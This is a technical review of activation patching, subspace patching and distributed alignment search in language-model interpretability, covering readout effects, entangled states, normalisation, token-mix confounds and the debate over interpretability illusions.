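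Most published maps patch a single position in one layer, which is only a partial cut because later layers can still read the other positions. The effect of such a patch depends on the model. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a film review whose positive and negative versions differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. At layer 2, patching only one of those words has roughly half the effect of patching every position.

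The effect of a partial cut can exceed the total effect. Patching both words in Pythia-410m gave a recovery of 120.3% at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, so the mixed run moved further than the source run. This happened in only one of the seven models tested on this task.

The guarantee at the readout also constrains the curve of effects at the final position. If both prompts end in the same token, patching that position has an effect of 0 before the first layer and 1 (full recovery) after the last, so the high value at the end of the curve is uninformative. The useful information is where the curve climbs and whether it overshoots or dips on the way.

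For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studies why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word right after an instruction not to use it. Rana copied the final position's state from a run without the instruction into a run with it, and measured the change in the forbidden word's probability. In layers 0 to 17, the change was below 0.01. When the model had obeyed the instruction, the patch raised the probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27, the last layer.

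Rana takes this as direct causal evidence that the late layers carry the instruction's effect. But the patch at layer 27 replaces the readout, so the 0.38 is the average difference between the word's probability without the instruction and with it. It would be the same if an earlier layer had produced the whole effect. The onset around layer 18 is better evidence. So is the result for cases where the model disobeyed, in which the patch lowered the probability by up to 0.15, at layer 24. Rana also has support that doesn't depend on patching. For prompts that strongly call for the forbidden word, the last layer's MLP added 12.4 to that word's logit when the model disobeyed and 9.7 when it obeyed.

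### Sites that no later layer reads

Patching the last layer's output at any position except the final one has exactly zero effect, because no later layer uses the output at those positions.

In some architectures, this inert region starts much earlier. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports patching experiments on several models, including Gemma-4-E4B. A transformer's attention heads normally read each position through a key and a value, two vectors that the current layer computes from that position's state. In Gemma-4-E4B, the last 18 of the 42 layers instead reuse keys and values from earlier layers, so from layer 23 on, the states at non-final positions cannot affect the answer.

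A patching map of Gemma-4-E4B would show the effect at earlier tokens disappearing by layer 23. In an ordinary transformer, that pattern could mean that the model had finished using those tokens, but here it would appear on every task.

When keys and values are reused, replacing every position's state at a layer is also no longer a complete cut, though the readout still is. After a patch at layer 30, for example, later layers still attend to keys and values from the base run, so the patch may not give the total effect.

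You et al. patched the final position only in the first 90% of the model's depth. This excludes the readout, but patching a site just before the cutoff may still have a large effect mainly because little computation remains after it.

### Information moves between positions

Between these extremes, the effect of a patch depends on where the information is at that depth. In Nanda's sweep of GPT-2 small, the effective patching site moved from the repeated name to the final position around layers 7 and 8. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) found a similar shift in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts were questions such as "Two months from March is", covering all 144 combinations of month and interval.

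They added steering vectors rather than copying states. To turn March into April, for example, they added the average difference between the states of the two month tokens. This worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. At the final token, they added the average difference in state between prompts the model answered with one month and prompts it answered with another. This worked mainly in the last third. They found the same two phases on tasks about days of the week and clock times.

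The cut argument alone predicts roughly this late success at the final token, since the vector comes from states that already lead to the desired answer. The early loss of effect at the month token is more informative, because the effect there has to reach zero by the last layer but doesn't have to fade with a third of the layers remaining.

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, show that copying the same position can transfer different things at different depths. They built 15 datasets in which a model must retrieve an item from a context, such as a story followed by a question about it. Suppose that the source prompt has a story set in Valencia and a question about the city, while the base prompt has a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the character's name. They copied the final position's whole state from source to base, one layer at a time. In Pythia-2.8b,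 the results on this kind of task fell into three ranges:

| Where the patch is | What the model answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | The base question about the base story | Bob |
| Layers 15 to 16 | The source question about the base story | Paris |
| After layer 27 | The source question about the source story | Valencia |

The middle result is striking because neither run gives that answer by itself. The patched model produced it as accurately as the model normally performs the task. The copied state evidently held the question but not yet the answer, and later layers applied the question to the base story. Across 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task showed a similar profile. It also appeared when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the state seems to represent the question's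 meaning rather than its wording or position.

A standard score could be misleading in this experiment. The logit difference between "Valencia" and "Bob" would rise at layer 16 because the patch suppresses "Bob". If the two logits ended up equal in a symmetric pair, recovery would be 0.5, which would suggest that half of the source answer had been transferred, even though none of it had and the model output "Paris" with high confidence.

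The layer where the patch starts to have an effect doesn't show where the model processed the question either. The effect jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15, but Variengien and Winsor think that much of the processing happens earlier, at the question's own tokens, and that attention then moves the result to the final position. If so, the jump would show where the result reaches the final position.

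A patch can also fail to change the prediction at a position that already holds the relevant information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count shapes in an image. This type of model splits the image into tiles and makes its prediction from an extra position called the CLS token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, but patching the token changed the prediction only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing the count from the object tiles into the CLS token, so later layers override what the patch inserted.

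In the final layers, the tiles showed the reverse pattern. Probes could decode the count from them, but patching them had no effect. At the last layer, both patching results follow from the architecture, because the prediction depends only on the CLS token.

### A late state holds many things at once

By the last layers, the state at the final position may hold the answer, its format, the topic and the model's confidence. Such a state is entangled, meaning that patching the whole state transfers all of these together.

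Suppose the base prompt is "Which city is the Colosseum in? Answer in one word." and the source prompt is "Which city hosted the Salon of 1767? Answer in a full sentence." The Salon was an art exhibition in Paris, and a full sentence about it would probably begin with "The". A researcher copies the final position's state at a late layer from the source run into the base run and finds a recovery of 0.5 for "Paris" against "Rome". The invented logits below show four ways this could happen.

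| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | "The" | Logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 11 | 7 | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| Base | 8 | 16 | 9 | −8 | 0 |
| Patch moves only the answer | 11 | 13 | 9 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Patch moves only the topic | 12 | 14 | 9 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Patch moves only the confidence | 9 | 11 | 9 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Patch moves only the format | 6 | 8 | 17 | −2 | 0.5 |

The topic of French art raises the logit for "Paris" along with those for other French words. Lower confidence flattens the logits, which lowers "Rome" the most. The full-sentence format lowers both city names, and "Rome" can drop more because it starts higher. Checking the logit for "The" would show whether the format is responsible, but we can't tell from these logits whether the patch transferred the answer or only the topic.

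A better pair of prompts produces a different output for each explanation. For example, the base could be "Which city is the Colosseum in? Answer in capitals." and the source "Which city is the Louvre in? Answer in lower case." Unpatched, the model should answer "ROME" to the base and "paris" to the source. The patched output becomes "PARIS" if the patch moves only the answer, "rome" if it moves only the format, and "paris" if it moves both. Both landmarks are famous, so confidence should differ little, although the topic still changes with the answer. This test only works below the readout, because a patch at the readout has to produce "paris".

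Zhang and Nanda encountered this problem on the John-and-Mary task, where replacing the repeated name changes both the answer and its position. With this corruption, patching missed most of the three name movers. When they instead changed the first two names and kept their positions fixed, almost every version of patching found all three. They recommend corrupting different tokens in turn where the task allows it.

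Experiments on trained models confirm that a single state can hold several variables. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used linear probes to recover the subject, verb and object of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." from the last layer's state at the full stop. The probes were highly accurate in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Copying that state would transfer all three variables, whether or not later computation uses them.

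Huang and Chang showed the transfer directly. They took an image with two objects and copied the middle-layer state of one of them into an image that contained only that object. The prediction rose from 1 to 2 even though the object was the same in both images, so the state must have held information about the whole image as well as the object. That information was imprecise. With three objects in the source image and one in the base image, the same kind of patch raised the prediction to 2 but never to 3.

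*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test in which the patch must change one attribute of a city without changing the others. For example, a patch meant to change the country of Paris should not change the answer to "Paris is on the continent of". Whole-state patching fails this test completely because it replaces everything in the state, including information about the other attributes.

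Even at the readout, most of the change a patch makes has little effect on the score. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle between the average change in the last state and the direction that determines the logit difference. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, so only about 18% of the change's length lay along that direction. Methods that learn which directions to copy try to isolate this component.

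### Does entanglement grow with depth?

The evidence is limited and mixed. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fitted a region to the states of each concept, using a cone around the concept's average direction, limited to a range of vector lengths. The paper took equal numbers of new examples with and without the concept and calculated what share of the states inside the region belonged to the concept. A score of 0.5 means that the region doesn't separate the concept from others at all, and 1 means perfect separation.

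In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score was 0.79 for concepts defined by groups of words and 0.57 for semantic categories labelled by people. Text concepts in this model overlapped more in deeper layers, while concepts in several vision encoders overlapped less.

*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a different pattern in Llama-3.1-70B. It compares the directions that best predict different attributes at each of the model's 80 layers. The directions were similar in early layers, which the paper attributes to token-level processing, and then diverged. They became more similar again in the middle layers and diverged again in the late ones. By this measure, attributes become less entangled towards the output.

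These results don't strictly conflict, because they concern different models, concepts and measures of overlap. Neither measures how later layers respond to a patch, and concepts in overlapping cones can still differ along a direction that later layers use. Overlap also matters mainly for subspace patching, because a whole-state patch transfers every variable in the state even when the model represents them separately.

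A safer claim is that the final position has access to more of the prompt's processed content in deeper layers. Variengien and Winsor's results fit this, since with increasing depth the copied state transfers first nothing, then the question, then the finished answer. But these results don't establish that every deep state is more entangled than every shallow one.

### Patches of equal size are not equal doses

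The residual stream usually gets longer with depth because each layer adds to it. Most current transformers normalise the state before each attention block and MLP, so the same added vector has less influence on a longer state. In the common form called RMS normalisation, a layer with a state of $d$ numbers reads

$$\text{norm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\,h}{\|h\|},$$

where $\gamma$ is a set of learned scaling factors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is omitted.

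Suppose a patch adds a vector $\delta$ at right angles to the state $h$. If $\delta$ is small, it turns the state by about $\|\delta\| / \|h\|$ radians. A vector of length 5 turns a state of length 50 by about 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, but a state of length 500 by only about 0.6 degrees. Noise or a steering vector of fixed length therefore turns the state much less at a deeper layer, where the state is longer.

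Two patches in late layers can move a state the same distance and have quite different effects, because the direction of the change also matters. Doubling the whole state at the readout doesn't change the logits, because the normalisation divides out the factor of 2. Doubling it halfway through the model can change the output, because it makes everything that later layers add smaller by comparison. Haim and McNamee found that in late layers, the angle between two states tracked how different the model's next-token predictions were, while the states' lengths varied in ways largely unrelated to the predictions.

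Dividing each patch's length by the length of the state would only partly correct for this, because a change in an early layer passes through many more layers, which can amplify it or compensate for it. The experimenter also doesn't choose the size of a whole-state patch. It is the distance between the two runs at that site, which also varies with depth. You et al. compared each patch with a random perturbation of equal length, which controls for size at one site but doesn't make two layers comparable.

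### When the predicted tokens create a depth effect

Apparent differences between early and late layers can also come from how a study scores the output. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits a common comparison, in which a researcher disturbs the early or late layers and measures how much more this hurts predictions on mathematical text than on encyclopedia text. When the difference is larger for the early layers, the natural conclusion is that they specialise in mathematics.

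Their measure is a difference of differences:

$$\big[D_E(\text{maths}) - D_E(\text{encyclopedia})\big] - \big[D_L(\text{maths}) - D_L(\text{encyclopedia})\big].$$

$D_E$ is the loss in accuracy from disturbing the first third of the layers, and $D_L$ is the loss from disturbing the last third. Disturbing a layer means moving its states 20% of the way towards the average state at the same position. Accuracy is measured on the model's prediction of the token three places after the visible text. A positive result would suggest that early layers specialise in mathematics.

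The result was positive in all five models they tested. They then separated the predicted tokens by type in three of the models. The model has to predict a bare space much more often in the maths solutions than in the encyclopedia articles.

| Model | Share of spaces, maths / encyclopedia | All tokens | Spaces only | Without spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1% / 2.5% | +0.025 | +0.52 | −0.025 |
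| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.5% / 2.8% | +0.043 | +0.82 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.2% / 2.7% | +0.042 | +0.72 | −0.013 |

Spaces alone produced the apparent specialisation, and removing them reversed it in all three models. Giving both texts the encyclopedia's mix of token types also reversed it in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma.

Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a space at 70% to 91% of positions in the maths text, whatever the right answer was. Accuracy on spaces rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. The disturbance seemed to help with mathematics only because spaces are common in that text. This is an example of a non-specific effect that looks like a finding about depth.

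Li and colleagues also checked whether the maths text had simply received a larger disturbance. After they equalised the size of the disturbance across the two texts, the overall effect was still positive, at +0.027, +0.040 and +0.040, so a difference in size between the texts doesn't explain it. However, they didn't equalise the size between early and late layers, and this check combined all token types.

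Replication across models would not have caught the error, because the same mix of tokens recurs across models. Li and colleagues tested other pairs of texts and rated each pair's risk of this problem using only the tokenizer. In the pairs rated high or medium risk, removing spaces reversed all 14 positive effects. Their method blends states rather than copying them from a paired prompt. Measuring a logit difference between two fixed answers avoids this confound, but the problem can return when a patching study averages accuracy over ordinary text or compares depth profiles between tasks with different kinds of answer.

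### One layer or a window of layers

When single-layer effects are weak, researchers sometimes patch several adjacent layers together and slide this window through the model. Researchers used this method to study MLPs in the original causal tracing work. The result describes the whole window, so a peak for a five-layer window centered on layer 16 could come from any one of layers 14 to 18, or from several of them together.

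Zhang and Nanda compared patching a window of MLP layers jointly with patching each MLP separately and adding up the effects. They used factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. Joint patching produced a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak at layer 15 was fairly weak when single layers were patched. Joint patching also typically raised the peak by at least 20% across other metrics and corruptions.

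Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each one separately. Joint patching may stop corrupted information from flowing through the layers inside the window, and several layers may together do something that none of them can do alone. Measuring the effect in probability can also widen the gap. Suppose the answer starts with a log-odds of −6, and each of two layers raises it by 3. Patching either one raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.047, so the two separate gains add up to about 0.09. Patching both raises the probability to 0.5, which is more than five times that gain, even though the layers' contributions to the log-odds are additive.

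Patching a window of layers is therefore useful for finding layers that matter jointly, but it exaggerates how concentrated the effect is. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. For whole-state patches at the final position, a window adds nothing in an ordinary transformer, because the patch at the window's last layer overwrites everything the earlier patches changed.

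## Can a learned subspace isolate one variable from an entangled state?

A late state may hold the answer, its format and the topic together. Subspace patching can copy only the part that holds the answer if the model stores these variables along separate directions. Researchers rarely know these directions in advance, so they often learn them with distributed alignment search (DAS). However, patching along a learned direction can make the output follow the hypothesised variable even when the model does not use that direction for the variable.

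### A direction made of two unrelated parts

For a single direction $v$ of length 1, the formula for subspace patching becomes

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v.$$

The patch reads one number off each state and moves the base state along $v$ by the difference. This changes the output only if the two runs differ along $v$ and later layers respond to movement along $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show that $v$ can get these two properties from two unrelated directions at right angles to each other:

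- A disconnected direction $u$, along which the runs differ but which no later layer reads.
- A dormant direction $t$, which later layers would respond to but which has the same value in both runs.

Let $v = (u + t)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\Delta = h_s - h_b$. Since $t \cdot \Delta = 0$, the patch moves the state by

$$h' - h_b = (v \cdot \Delta)\,v = \tfrac{1}{2}(u \cdot \Delta)(u + t).$$

Only the movement along $t$ affects later layers, not the movement along $u$. Patching either direction alone would do nothing. An equal mixture has the largest effect because, with weights $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$, the movement along $t$ is proportional to $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which peaks at 45 degrees.

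Their toy network turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which is $x$ again. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Here is what happens when we patch from the input 5 into the input 1:

| Patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
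| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the same output as patching the third unit, but without changing that unit. It sets the second unit to 2, although the second unit is 0 on every natural input.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether to ignore the first or the second name, and the name movers in later layers use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but earlier work had found that it contributes little.

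In the base prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the model must complete "John gave a book to". The source prompt swaps the first two names. The right answer is Mary in both, so the total effect is close to zero and the usual recovery score would be useless. But if a patch transfers only the position signal, the model should ignore the wrong name and answer "John". Makelov and colleagues measured how often the model answered "John" and what share of the logit difference between Mary and John the patch removed, where 100% means a tie.

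They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions lie in its null space and have no effect on the MLP's output. In the residual stream, every direction is read by at least one later head, so they used the directions that three name mover heads don't read.

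| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers "John" |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

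Copying only the learned direction in the MLP has a sizeable effect, although copying the whole activation slightly helps the right answer. Most of the direction's effect depends on a part of it that the rest of the model cannot read. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when its unread part is removed. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

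Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that sit between two communicating components. The output matrix has full rank, so for any feature, some hidden direction can write it to the residual stream. The hidden activations also keep much of the information that the MLP receives, so some null-space direction will probably separate the feature's two values. Neither argument depends on what the MLP has learned. To test this, they gave a copy of the MLP random weights and trained a direction in it. They then patched along that direction and added the resulting change in the copy's output to the real MLP's output. This removed more of the logit difference than the original direction did.

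They found a similar pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not if the direction's null-space part was removed. Copying the whole MLP activation had little effect. Meng and colleagues had previously changed facts by making a rank-one edit to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, a one-direction intervention closely approximated these edits, and it also relied on the null space. This could explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

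### Is the effect an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label and also question the evidence. (Geiger helped to develop DAS and is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper under dispute.)

They argue, on conceptual grounds, that a good representation may well overlap with the null space, because inputs make a network's states vary along certain directions and nothing forces those directions to avoid the null space of the next matrix. They agree that the geometry Makelov and colleagues describe will be common, but consider it a fact about how networks represent things. If a patch along such a direction works, they would see that as interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

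The toy network partly supports them. If we rotate its axes so that one lies along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, this direction appears to carry the input to the output, and the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but respond that in a real model, an equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, even though different components seem to do different jobs.

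Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the null-space part is a bad test, because even the third unit of the toy network fails it. The part of $(0, 0, 1)$ outside the null space is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector from 5 into 1 raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The effect is this small because the vector is left at its length of 0.45, which shrinks both the measured difference between the activations and the change made by the patch. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as they say the original code did, the output is 5, which is the full effect. They say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but this appears to be a mistake. The rescaled test also passes the mixed direction, so it can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. It is more informative for a real MLP, whose output has 768 dimensions.

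Wu and colleagues note that the MLP direction changed the answer only 4.2% of the time. They would count this as a failure to find anything, since their own DAS experiments on Alpaca reached about 85%. They reproduced the main numbers, about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, so the disagreement is about interpretation. They also criticise the percentage measure, because moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as removing about half of the logit difference. That is true, but GPT-2 starts this task with an average logit difference of about 3.3. Removing 46.7% of that would cut the odds in favour of the right name by a factor of four or five, which isn't trivial for one direction in one component.

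Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to produce one known answer, and many directions could probably do that. This objection doesn't apply to the John-and-Mary experiment, which tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

The best argument for calling the MLP result an illusion is that the alternative is implausible. If the MLP really represented name position in a way that matters, it would need two strong signals that almost exactly cancel whenever the model runs normally. The same would have to be true of nearly every MLP in a similar place, including one with random weights. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation to compare against, so this argument rests on plausibility. It still seems enough to reject the claim that GPT-2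 uses this MLP to pass on name position. Wu and colleagues' reading is easier to defend as a claim about what the model could do if pushed along that direction.

### How a part can have a larger effect than the whole

Patching a learned direction also often has a larger effect than patching the whole state, even though it copies only part of that state. Tigges and colleagues trained a DAS direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b, and it scored 109.8% on their logit-difference measure. Their code patched the direction at every position of a layer. Patching the whole state at those positions scores exactly 100%, because all later computation depends on them.

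Tanyel and Ayvaz answer this with a short derivation. Let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the state, so that a small movement $m$ changes the logit difference by about $w \cdot m$. Whole-state patching moves the state by $\Delta$, and its effect is $w \cdot \Delta$. Patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 moves the state by $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, and its effect is

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

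If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are directions at right angles that span the whole space, the pieces $(d_i \cdot \Delta)\,d_i$ add up to $\Delta$. Therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(d_i) = w \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i \cdot \Delta)\,d_i = w \cdot \Delta.$$

To first order, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

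Take $w = (2, -1)$ and $\Delta = (1, 1)$. Whole-state patching has an effect of $2 - 1 = 1$. Patching the first coordinate has an effect of 2, and patching the second has an effect of −1. Other directions can do slightly better than the first coordinate. The best one lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, and its effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{10}\big) \approx 2.08.$$

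The direction at right angles to it has an effect of about −1.08, so the total is still 1.

Patching a part of the state can have a larger effect than patching the whole, whether or not the part isolates the variable from something working against it. If the first coordinate held the city and the second held an unrelated variable that favoured the rival answer, patching only the first would isolate the city, as the researcher wanted. But the excess also appears when there is nothing to remove. Suppose that $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so the input changes only the first coordinate. Patching that coordinate gives an effect of 1, the same as patching the whole. Patching along the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ gives 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the input leaves that coordinate unchanged.

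This is closely related to the dormant pathway. If $w$ and $\Delta$ are at right angles, patching the whole state has no effect to first order, but patching along the direction halfway between them does. However, a patch through a dormant pathway need not have a larger effect than patching the whole state. In the toy network, patching along the mixed direction gives an output of 5, the same as copying the whole state.

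### The training objective decides the size of the effect

The network sets the range of effects that a single direction can have, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction falls. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source answer becomes more probable, so training can push the patch's effect past that of patching the whole state.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They tested at the readout, where whole-state patching gives exactly the total effect. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task they kept, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. For a film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the DAS effect was 3.0 times the total effect.

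They then changed only the objective, keeping the same starting directions. One objective used squared error to penalize results above or below each pair's total effect, and the median result was 3.0% away from that effect. Another rewarded matching the source run's whole next-token distribution, and its medians were 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect. This is good evidence that most of the excess comes from the objective.

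A competing variable could still have weakened the effect of the whole-state patch. For example, pairs meant to change a subject from singular to plural also changed the noun, as in "minister" and "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed. DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations of model and task. In the two-name version of the John-and-Mary task, the excess also remained on new sentence templates, so ordinary overfitting does not fully explain it.

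The size of the excess is also predictable. If all pairs share one readout direction, and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the average change in the state, the largest possible effect relative to the whole is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

At the median angle of 79.7 degrees, this comes to about 3.3. On tasks with two possible answers, the formula used angles from the training pairs to predict the largest effect on test pairs, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, whose limit on final logits makes the approximation less accurate.

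Minimizing cross-entropy doesn't always maximize the logit difference. In some sentences where the rival answer was "ever", the models already gave that word a probability below 1%. Lowering its logit further would have raised the logit difference but barely reduced the cross-entropy.

The sentiment direction that motivated the question is weak evidence for the excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code, the direction scored 114.7%, with an uncertainty interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%. The systematic tests are much stronger evidence that the excess is real.

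### Learned directions inside the network

Most sites before the readout are not complete cuts, so the effect of whole-state patching has to be measured at each one. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in the six smallest models, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region that the change in the input could reach. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them (about 90%), and the median excess at these sites was 0.14 times the total effect.

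In the film review, for example, copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while copying only the learned direction produced 86%. A researcher who saw only the second number would probably conclude that this site was central to the task.

Much of this excess comes from changes in attention. Suppose a head's attention to a site depends on a score whose gradient is $a$. Whole-state patching changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$, which is zero if the head reads none of the difference between the runs. Patching along a direction halfway between $a$ and $\Delta$ can still raise the score by $\tfrac{1}{2}\|a\|\,\|\Delta\|$. The head may then attend to a site that it would have ignored in both runs. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their base-run values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept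 90% of its effect. This algebra shows how the excess can arise, but it was no better than simpler measures for predicting where it would occur.

The effect of patching a trained direction also depends on the training objective. Directions trained to match the total effect had effects larger than whole-state patching, by a median of 0.09 of the total effect, because most sites don't produce the whole effect by themselves. Directions trained to match the site's own whole-state effect came close to it. That is partly true by construction, since the objective sets that value as the target, and it doesn't show that the trained direction is the one the model uses. The difference between the average states of the two classes is a more useful comparison because it isn't trained towards an output. Patching along this direction also had an effect close to that of whole-state patching.

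Benchmarks that rank methods by effect size can therefore rank the wrong method highest. On CausalGym, a set of 29 grammatical tasks, the published DAS scores are a median of two to three times those of whole-state patching. The released code swaps the token positions of the base and source runs, which affects 19 of the tasks. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected this, probes and differences of means scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS still scored above it at all five model sizes they reran.

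### Comparing a learned effect with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with an uncertainty interval. Use the site's best context, meaning either the site alone or what it adds when patched together with one other region of the layer, whichever is larger.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
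3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In every case they also suggest freezing attention to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. The table shows some of their results for the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects in units of the total effect.

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Removed by freezing attention |
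|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 88% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The check would flag the MLP direction in GPT-2, because patching it removed 46.7% of the logit difference, while patching the whole activation increased the difference by 8%. It would also flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, which removed 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. This excess doesn't mean the direction is wrong, because the check measures the size of an effect, not which variable the direction represents. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a direction is good either, as the toy network shows.

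When variables are entangled, the effect of patching the whole state is a fair standard for one variable only if the prompts differ in little else. If they also differ in a second variable that pushes the output the other way, patching a direction that perfectly isolates the first variable will have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Methods that learn which part of the state to copy therefore still need well-matched prompt pairs.

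### When the map can be any function

DAS can only find variables that lie along straight directions. A model might store a variable in some curved arrangement, in which case a more flexible method could seem like an improvement. The method would pass the state through an invertible function $\phi$, swap some of the resulting coordinates and convert the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_b), \phi(h_s))\big).$$

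In DAS, $\phi$ is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function at each layer, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets these assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always give different states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
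3. At every layer, some state exists that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every state identifies its input, $\phi$ can in effect look up which two inputs an experimenter has combined. If a state exists for every output, $\phi^{-1}$ can return a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The function then does the computation, so the experiment doesn't show how the network does it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

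The assumptions are fairly mild. The paper proves that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The third can fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies, but earlier work suggests it usually holds in practice.

The theorem about arbitrary functions would matter little in practice if such functions couldn't be trained, so the experiments used a small trained invertible neural network as $\phi$. The task was again to predict the right name, and the hypothesised variable was the order in which the names appeared. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, swaps with this network matched the algorithm almost perfectly, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. Rotations did much worse on random weights, and in the 410-million-parameter model their accuracy rose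 roughly in line with the model's own ability at the task.

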